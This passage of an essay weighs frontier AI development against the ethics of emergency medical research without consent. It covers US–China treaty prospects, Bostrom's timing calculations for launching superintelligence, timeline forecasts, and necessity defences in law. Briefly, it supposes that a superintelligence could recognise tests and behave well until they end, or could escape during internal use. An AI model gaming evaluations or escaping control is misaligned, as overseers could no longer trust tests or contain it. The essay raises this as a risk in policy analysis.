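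Other critics might find the treaty too weak. It would leave the chips in existence, so a country that broke it openly could resume training before anyone could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would leave a decade or more to respond, but Scher and colleagues thought the world was less likely to agree to this, and they wanted people to be able to keep using present AI systems.

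A third group thinks a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do most of the research on making AI safe. The proposal calls this a gamble. Early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and their answers might not be trustworthy. If they could solve it and be trusted, a treaty that halted development for decades would make people give up a great deal for little gain in safety.

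The treaty's design has also become dated since November 2025. Scher and colleagues said that the treaty needed to come into force before companies trained AI that could do a large part of AI research, because afterwards governments would need more invasive controls, covering how people run models as well as how they train them. If AI is now speeding up its own development as much as Amodei says, that deadline has arguably passed, and interviews with a few thousand researchers would no longer cover all the research, because AI would be doing some of it. The basic approach could still work, but it would need stricter inspections than its designers described.

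They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggested starting with transparency and measures to build confidence, and adding the restrictions later.

### What Washington and Beijing did in late 2026

The day after Amodei published his essay, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but said that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He was more worried about losing America's lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

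On September 26, just after a summit with President Xi in Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI with climate change, which he calls a hoax. He also ruled out working with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

The developers say that they would slow down if rivals did, but that rivals won't. Trump made a different argument, that the United States should not slow down because it was winning. But a country with a large lead can spend some time on safety without falling behind. If the lead is as large as he says, the fear of losing the race to China within months is exaggerated. A lead of only six months would make that fear more reasonable, but it would also strengthen the case for an agreement that binds both sides.

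Meanwhile, the two governments were talking. China announced a dialogue on AI after an earlier summit in May, but the United States had issued no similar statement when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first session had taken place by September 24, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the September summit, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss how to notify each other about AI incidents. They reached no binding agreement, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

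Some supporters of the dialogue never wanted it to produce a treaty. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it should remain a modest exchange of technical practices on shared problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, and should exclude export controls. Such an exchange might survive the rivalry better than an ambitious negotiation, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

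On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down, and Chinese companies don't seem to be planning to. Zhipu, one of the leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

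Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But the next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI.

The only specific guardrail to emerge concerns the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent also wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.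 He said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be why the two sides could reach it, since it doesn't weaken either side's position in the race.

*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found few results from the trip. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Earlier in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A treaty that tracked every chip would need much closer cooperation over the same hardware.

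### Is coordination unworkable or untried?

None of this shows that coordination would fail. In these accounts, neither government has offered the other specific terms for a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea before any negotiations, and Xi has called for safety and human control without proposing a slower pace. The developers may be right that China would keep going, but so far that is a prediction.

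The medical rule allows a trial if the available treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory", and defenders of the race could point out that a treaty on superintelligence is unproven. But in medicine an unproven treatment is a reason to test, and the new treatment is unproven too. Building frontier AI under competitive pressure has no better record of avoiding catastrophe than a treaty does. At most, this reading would put the two options on an equal footing, with no evidence favouring the one that developers already prefer.

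A better reply is that a company has to deal with the world as it is. Suppose a hospital has plenty of blood but its director refuses to release any. A doctor with a dying patient might reasonably use a substitute, because that doctor can't get blood. But the hospital couldn't use the director's refusal to justify a programme of experiments without consent, and anyone reviewing the programme would tell the director to release the blood.

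AI companies are in the doctor's position when they say that they can't make China or the White House agree, but they would be in the director's position if they lobbied against the agreements whose absence they cite. Amodei's public call for coordination counts in his favour. The US government is much closer to the director's position, since it could make China an offer and has decided not to, so it can't reasonably cite the lack of an agreement as proof that there is no alternative.

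The history of arms control suggests that an agreement on AI would depend heavily on verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to detect. In 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. That treaty provided for inspectors, some of whom were stationed for years outside a missile factory in the other country, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Data centres are easier to find than laboratories growing bacteria, but it is harder to tell what their chips are doing than to count missiles, and a stolen model could be hidden on a few hard drives.

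Two fairly inexpensive tests could remove some of the uncertainty. The two countries could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors and see whether they could tell training from ordinary use. Each could also hide some chips and see how many the other side found. If the inspectors did badly even with full access, the treaty would be unsatisfactory whatever the two countries promised. Good results would greatly weaken the argument that nobody can trust a rival to comply.

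The companies' own behaviour will also provide evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently held back some of their work. If embedded evaluators reported over the next few months that competitors had slowed too, the claim that restraint only lets careless companies take the lead would look wrong, at least within the United States. If competitors used the time to catch up, that would support the claim, but it would also be a reason for binding rules.

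China's answer to a serious offer would be the most direct evidence of whether a treaty is a satisfactory alternative. If China refused specific and verifiable terms, or accepted them and then cheated, that would be strong evidence that it isn't. Even an acceptable treaty might come too late, just as blood that arrives tomorrow can't help someone who is bleeding to death tonight. But a surgeon would call the blood bank before concluding that, and a government should likewise propose a treaty before claiming that it would come too late. One opportunity to do so is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again and are expected to settle import duties.

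## Whether those exposed to the risk stand to benefit directly

Item (a)(3) of the American rule requires preclinical evidence that the treatment may help the patients in the study, and it requires that the risks be reasonable in their situation. AI development exposes everyone to risk, so a developer would need evidence that everyone may benefit.

A careful developer might claim to make catastrophe less likely than its rivals would. It might also promise that superintelligence will give people much longer and healthier lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed argument for that benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

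### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a healthy person who plays it risks a life that was not otherwise in danger. The forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 30, 2026) puts the idea more bluntly: "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

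The analysis is "person-affecting", which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. In its simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the figure for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

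(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If success added only 20 years, the average person would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

These limits are for an average person, and they vary with how many years someone has left. With the same illustrative gain of 20 years, someone with 8 years left could accept a risk of up to 1 − 8/28, or about 71%. A child with 75 years left could accept only 1 − 75/95, or about 21%. At a risk of 50%, launching would raise the older person's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cut the child's from 75 to about 48.

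Doctors can deal with such differences by choosing whom to treat. If an operation helps the very old but is too dangerous for children, surgeons operate only on the very old. Nobody can launch superintelligence only for people over 80, so no single decision about whether to launch it can suit everyone.

Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours moving faster. This is a reasonable point about a dying patient or someone in desperate poverty. But the direct-benefit condition in emergency research protects each subject, so a benefit on average doesn't satisfy it if some subjects can expect to lose.

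### How long it would pay to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. The cost of waiting is that some people die in the meantime. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2.5% of people die each year and that launching today carries a 20% risk. An immediate launch gives each person an 80% chance of reaching the new era. After a year's delay, 97.5% would still be alive to face the launch, so waiting pays if

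0.975 × (1 − p) > 0.80, which means p < about 18%,

where p is the risk after the delay. Safety research would have to remove about a tenth of the risk in that year.

Bostrom generalises this by assuming that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months.

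A fuller version adds three assumptions. People discount future years by 3% a year, life after a successful launch is twice as good, and each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. The table shows some of the best launch delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* under these assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
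|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Most of the delays are short. Very fast safety research soon leaves little risk to remove. If the research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the starting risk is very high.

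Launching after a short delay can still be dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is about 21% on the best launch date. By this calculation, launching then is worth the risk because waiting longer would lose more expected life than it saved.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to launch. His slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means that developers should build such a system quickly and then pause before deploying it widely. In one scenario, the system would normally be five years away and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. If developers could speed up the work as much as they liked, it would be best to have the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which would reduce the risk at launch to about 10%. He considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead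 on such a pause, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up.

The assumed death rate overstates the harm of waiting. A constant rate of 2.5% a year implies that people live 40 more years on average, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the population. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% risk to just over 19%. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay in the simple formula rises from eight months to roughly a decade. The fuller version uses the same 2.5% death rate, but discounting reduces its effect.

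### People who don't exist yet

Many commenters on the forum LessWrong criticized *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for focusing on people alive today. Oliver Habryka compared this outlook to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to stay alive. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out.

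Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. His earlier papers did this for the interests of future generations. He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

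That is a good defence of writing the paper, but the results change greatly if people care even moderately about the future. One reader reran the simple formula assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live more than 1,000 years on average. If success did bring such long lives, each person would lose only a small part of the gain through a decade of extra caution.

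The narrow focus does suit the emergency research exception, which requires a benefit to the people in the study. But investigators still can't ignore harm to others. If an experimental treatment could cure patients but might infect their families, a review board would want to know about that risk. Similarly, an AI developer can't count benefits to future people as direct benefits, but it still has to consider the harm of preventing those people from existing.

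### How large the benefit would be, and other ways to get it

Another reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk was quite high. He said his later calculations depend on it less, because they discount distant years and value each extra year less than the one before.

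In the simple model, a large enough promised benefit can outweigh almost any doubt about whether it will arrive. Suppose a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400 years of life, and otherwise left people with their usual 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be about 77%. In medical research, an investigator with weak evidence for a drug can't win approval by promising a greater benefit.

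Most people probably don't value extra years in that way either. Bostrom says few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His formulas also leave out any outcome worse than death. One commenter warned that the few people who controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and thought this was becoming more likely. If that is a serious possibility, the acceptable risk is lower.

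Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live much longer. A reader objected that the paper examines rates of safety progress closely but doesn't estimate how likely other medical advances are to extend life. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine or in freezing people for later revival would be good reasons to wait longer. But he noted that longevity medicine has advanced slowly, hardly anyone chooses to be frozen, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people while they waited.

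In the paper, he had already considered the effect of such advances. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Most people alive today could then expect to live to see it, and safety researchers would have half a century to reduce the risk.

The likelihood of those advances is therefore very important, because people who may soon have a safer treatment have less reason to accept the risks of superintelligence now. Bostrom accepts that AI systems short of superintelligence might help to bring the advances about, and he takes this as a reason to pause late, when the available systems would be most useful to medicine. It could equally be a reason to put more effort into narrower medical AI first.

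### Who decides about the operation

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised the objection that matters most for consent, which is that the analysis left out the patient's preferences, as if a central planner would decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom disagreed: "In the surgery example, the patient presumably gets to make the final decision." He said the analysis could inform that decision, just as it could inform decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them. He added that the processes that determine the outcome will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

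This is a fair account of the paper's purpose. A surgeon can calculate an operation's survival rate without claiming a right to operate. For the same reason, though, the paper can't justify proceeding without consent. A patient considering heart surgery is normally awake and has time to think, so the surgeon must ask for consent, however good the odds. A developer who compares building AI to surgery has to accept that they must ask too.

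In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". That is true of Bostrom's paper, but not of the later exchange. Häggström thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people want what the calculations assume. If average people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than name a percentage.

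Häggström is also guessing, but the disagreement shows why the people exposed to the risk need to be asked. The best launch date depends on how much they discount the future, how risk-averse they are and how good their lives are now, and other people judge these things badly. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, most of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers systematically underestimated how much they wanted the time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value staying alive, but it is also a reason not to decide what people's interests are without asking them.

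In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says that the "risk" in his formulas could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. The formulas then treat a 20% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a fifth of the population. One reader gave the more extreme example of killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% can live for another 1,400 years, and thought that people would overwhelmingly find this morally reprehensible. But if surgeons perform an operation with a 20% death rate on a thousand people, about two hundred will die, and we don't call the surgeons murderers, because each patient knew the odds and agreed to them.

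### What would count as preclinical evidence

Before an emergency trial, investigators usually have years of evidence from laboratories and animals, and often from small trials with patients who could consent. Even good preclinical evidence justifies only a hope of benefit. In one American trial under the emergency exception, investigators gave the hormone progesterone to people with severe head injuries. Many animal studies and two small trials in patients had suggested it would save lives, but the investigators stopped the large trial early, after enrolling 882 people, because progesterone wasn't helping.

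AI already helps scientists with difficult problems, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, so it is reasonable to expect that more capable systems would speed up medical research. It is less clear whether they would stop ageing, or how soon. The tools that predict protein shapes are also narrow systems, so their success supports building more systems of this kind at least as much as it supports building superintelligence.

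Evidence that people would survive to enjoy the benefits is much harder to get. Safety researchers can study today's models, much as drug developers study animals, but a drug that is safe in animals can still harm people. In 2006, six healthy men in London took an experimental antibody at about 1/500 of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six were soon in intensive care with failing organs, though they survived. A superintelligence may differ from today's models at least as much as people differ from monkeys, particularly if it can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

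Bostrom's pause before deployment comes closest to a preclinical stage, because researchers would be studying the actual system rather than a weaker one. He expects their tests to be imprecise. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. If the risk stayed the same between tests, that system would pass three in a row about half the time, compared with about 73% of the time for a system with a 10% risk and less than 1% for one with an 80% risk. Researchers could use such tests to identify a very dangerous system, but could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

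The comparison also holds only if nobody outside the laboratory is in danger before launch. Drug developers can test a new compound on mice without exposing the public. But thieves could steal an advanced AI model before its release, or the model could escape or cause harm while its developer used it internally. If so, the public is already exposed while researchers are still finding out whether exposure is acceptable. Developers would then need evidence of safety before building the system quickly, as well as before deploying it.

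They could collect some of that evidence now. Before training each model, a developer could publish predictions of how it will behave in dangerous situations, and outside evaluators could check them. If the predictions kept coming true as the models became more capable, that would be a reason to trust them more for the next model. Repeated surprises would be a reason to stop. For evidence of benefit, clinical trials could show whether treatments developed with AI lengthen people's lives. None of this would prove that superintelligence was safe, but the medical rule requires studies that support the hope of benefit, not proof. Bostrom's calculations assume the benefit without providing evidence for it.

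### Whether the risk is reasonable

In October, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. For someone with 40 years left, a gamble at those odds breaks even only if success adds 40 more years. At Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, success would need to add about 4 to 13 years. Those gains are far smaller than 1,400 years, and they might not be far-fetched if AI could cure cancer and heart disease.

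Review boards compare a risky treatment with the other treatments available, as well as with no treatment. Surgeons can't defend a dangerous operation by saying that the patient will eventually die without it if a much safer operation will probably be ready next year and the patient will probably live that long. If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, some people could reasonably accept a high risk for their own sake, but the relevant comparison is often with a later launch. Even in Bostrom's calculations, when the risk starts at 50% and safety research makes reasonable progress, waiting for years is better than launching now.

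A launch of superintelligence would lack the safeguards of a randomised trial, even though the wide disagreement among experts may resemble clinical equipoise, the professional uncertainty that allows a medical trial to go ahead. In a randomised trial, half of the patients continue to receive standard care, and the data monitoring committee can recommend stopping if the others do badly. A launch would have no control group, and if it went badly there might be nobody left alive to stop it.

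Some developers claim the more modest benefit of reducing a danger that their rivals would create anyway. In the earlier example, a careful developer's participation reduced the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If that were true, the people exposed would benefit directly, because they would be less likely to die. For a person with 40 years left, a reduction of two percentage points would add about ten months of life expectancy. This argument doesn't depend on a cure for ageing, but it does depend on the developer's effect on its rivals, which is uncertain.

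### Gains to a company, a country or later generations

Research ethicists usually distinguish direct benefits, which come from the treatment itself, from incidental ones such as free check-ups. Review boards don't count payment as a benefit when they weigh a study's risks, because otherwise investigators could justify any risk by paying enough.

A company's profits clearly don't count as a direct benefit to the people exposed to the risk, even if the company uses them for safety research. Sharing the profits with everyone in the world would address some complaints about fairness, but the money would still be payment for bearing a risk. The usefulness of present chatbots doesn't justify the danger from future systems either, because people can have those chatbots without that danger.

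The gains to a country are harder to classify. If an American lead in AI prevented an authoritarian state from dominating the world, many people outside the United States would benefit too, and someone in Kenya might reasonably prefer that outcome. But an advantage for the United States may not benefit everyone, and it could be a serious loss for people in China. A trial would not meet the condition if it exposed patients at two hospitals to a risk but offered the benefit at only one. The developer would likewise have to show how the lead protects people in other countries, including rivals of the United States.

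Benefits to later generations don't count either, since the FDA refused to base the exception on gains to society. This may seem harsh if a successful superintelligence would give trillions of future people wonderful lives, but researchers may accept a sacrifice for others only from someone who has agreed to make it. Patients agree to one when they join a trial that is unlikely to help them, and volunteers have let researchers infect them with malaria to test vaccines.

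## Whether the time window is short and who made it short

Item (a)(5) of the American rule requires investigators to define the therapeutic window. The text in eCFR sets no maximum length, so the window can be long, but a longer window also gives investigators more time in which they must try to reach a representative.

To meet this condition, AI developers would have to say when their window closes, give evidence for that date, and use the time before it to ask people for their consent. Developers also helped to create the race that they say leaves them so little time, whereas investigators in emergency medicine rarely cause the emergency they study, such as a cardiac arrest.

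### How much consultation fits into a window

Doctors can sometimes measure the time window quite precisely. In a trial of more than 20,000 injured patients, the drug tranexamic acid reduced deaths from bleeding when doctors gave it within three hours of the injury, but seemed to increase them after that. Three hours is often long enough to phone a husband or wife, whereas paramedics in RAMPART had a minute or two, which was only enough time to treat the patient.

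A few weeks or months would allow much more. In 2008 the US Congress passed a bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for one. Greece held a national referendum in July 2015, eight days after its prime minister announced it. That was too little time for a well-informed vote, but enough for people to say no. Ireland did more to inform voters before its referendum on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens heard experts and debated the issue over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, and the country voted the following year. With several years, governments can hold elections on an issue or negotiate a treaty.

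None of these would get consent from every individual, but all of them would let people refuse collectively. If the AI window were three months, a developer would therefore be excused from waiting for a treaty but would still have to consult people.

### Whether anyone can date the AI window

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

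Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower standard in his forecasts, "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as an AI agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expected full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements, three to six years after that.

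A panel of experts surveyed in April and May gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore only about 20% (80% × 25%).

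The different definitions don't explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a harder standard than beating a 90th-percentile professional.

The panel's record suggests that its dates are too late. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

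People who forecast short timelines have been surprised too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario for 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them, though they admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses". Less than three months later, they concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, an outcome that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance.

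Choosing the right expert wouldn't produce a narrow window either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A review board would be unlikely to accept a protocol in which the time window could close anywhere between next February and 2065. A cautious developer could plan for the early end of that range, which is sensible when being late would be disastrous. But a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has five minutes or five hours should phone the family immediately, and an uncertain AI deadline is likewise an argument for starting to ask people for consent now.

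### The date a capability arrives is not the deadline

These forecasts all estimate when AI will have certain abilities. A therapeutic window closes when treatment stops working, which may be much earlier or later than the forecast date, depending on the treatment. An agreement to limit training is easiest to reach before AI does most AI research, while safety researchers can't study a dangerous model until somebody has built it. For a developer that wants to stay ahead of careless rivals, the window closes when it can no longer catch up.

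Nobody knows when that would be. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival, and its AI then makes its research three times as fast while the rival continues at the ordinary pace. After another six months, the company is ahead by 18 months of ordinary work, and the rival may never catch up. But if the rival steals the model, the lead disappears. The forecast of 2027 is compatible with both cases, even though a short delay could decide the race in the first and the lead would matter little in the second.

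Lifland and colleagues worry about the second case. They think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. They also say companies are not on track to make such a system safe. They conclude it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement.

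So an early date doesn't by itself favour going ahead. The chance to stop may run out before the chance to go ahead does, because a government can prevent a training run but can't undo what people learn from one. If only a few months are left, those are also the months when the public could most usefully refuse.

### Who shortened the window

Developers have a lot of control over how quickly AI advances, whereas doctors can't choose how quickly an injured brain dies. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Developers chose to use their models for this work, and the recent pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that developers could use the models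 less.

Developers have also let a lot of time pass. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. More than eight years later, neither OpenAI nor its main rivals have asked the public whether to continue. If an investigator sat next to a telephone for most of a three-hour window and then said there was no time to call the family, the review board would ask why the investigator had not called earlier.

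The emergency research exception has no clause about emergencies that investigators cause. Criminal law and international law both address self-created necessity, where a party invokes an emergency it helped cause. The reasoning applies to developers even if they break no law, because they too are using an emergency to justify something that would otherwise need permission.

### Self-created necessity in criminal law

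The defence of necessity lets someone break a law to prevent a greater harm, for instance by running a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital. Morawetz's *Justification* quotes the version in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for state legislatures. Under section 3.02(2), people who recklessly or negligently bring about their own emergency lose the defence, but only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict.

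Morawetz describes a driver who drives a car knowing its brakes are defective, then swerves into a shop window to avoid a pedestrian. The driver was right to swerve, and under the Code would have a defence against a charge of breaking the window on purpose. But the driver is still liable for damaging it recklessly, because of the earlier decision to drive the car.

Some legislatures have been stricter than the Code. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute copies the Code's rule on fault but adds a requirement that the harm be imminent. New York allows the defence only when the emergency arose "through no fault of the actor", so drivers with bad brakes may have no defence there. Hoffheimer notes in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence. The Code is therefore a poor guide to American law, though it is still useful for thinking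 about blame.

Morawetz adds that courts generally refuse to consider the defence when people disagree politically or morally about which harm is greater. Someone who trespasses to protest against a war can't ask a jury to decide that the war is the greater evil, because the government has already made that decision. The AI race involves a similar disagreement, since some people think a careless rival is the greater danger and others think the race itself is. A developer that relies on necessity is asking to settle this question for everyone.

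### Hungary and the Danube dams

Governments can plead necessity too. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may break an international obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". But paragraph 2(b) rules out the plea entirely if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". Unlike the Model Penal Code, Article 25 does not distinguish between the state's fault in creating the situation and its later choice to break the obligation.

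The best-known case concerns dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build them at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros for electricity, navigation and flood protection. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, saying the project endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in 1997.

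The Court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its natural environment. But it found the danger too uncertain and too far off, and said that the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. Hungary also had other ways to protect its water, such as putting gravel into the river or purifying the water, though purification would have cost more. The two countries were already negotiating, and the talks might have changed the project.

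Hungary would have lost even if it had proved an emergency, because it "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about." It had agreed to the treaty after many technical studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons. In 1989 it asked to speed the work up, then suspended it three months later.

The Court said that a peril in the distant future could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. *Choice of Evils in Colorado* quotes a similar ruling from a court elsewhere, which rejected "any mechanical measurement" of how close a danger must be. The commission's commentary, in the United Nations edition, allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. So a developer wouldn't have to prove exactly when a rival would overtake it, but it would need clear evidence of the particular danger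 it relied on. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Hungary lost while trying to stop a project it considered dangerous, so the judgment doesn't simply favor caution about technology. A government that broke a treaty to halt AI development might lose for the same reasons. A legislature that banned superintelligence at home would not normally need the plea, because it already has the authority to make laws.

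There is also some doubt about how firmly the rule is established. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, argues that Article 25 may not reflect existing customary law. He points out that the Court relied on a draft of the article without examining how states behaved, and that the commission then cited the Court in support of the final version. Tribunals have also found the rule hard to apply. After Argentina's financial crisis in the early 2000s, one tribunal held that the government had contributed substantially to the crisis, while another held that this had not been shown.

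### Which participants made the emergency

Successful appeals to necessity have usually involved a danger that somebody else created. In 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards the English coast. Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil after other remedies had failed, and no government protested. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas because another hunting season was about to start and might exterminate the seals. It called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a lasting agreement. In both cases the danger was clear and the response was limited, and Russia responded by banning the dangerous activity rather than joining in.

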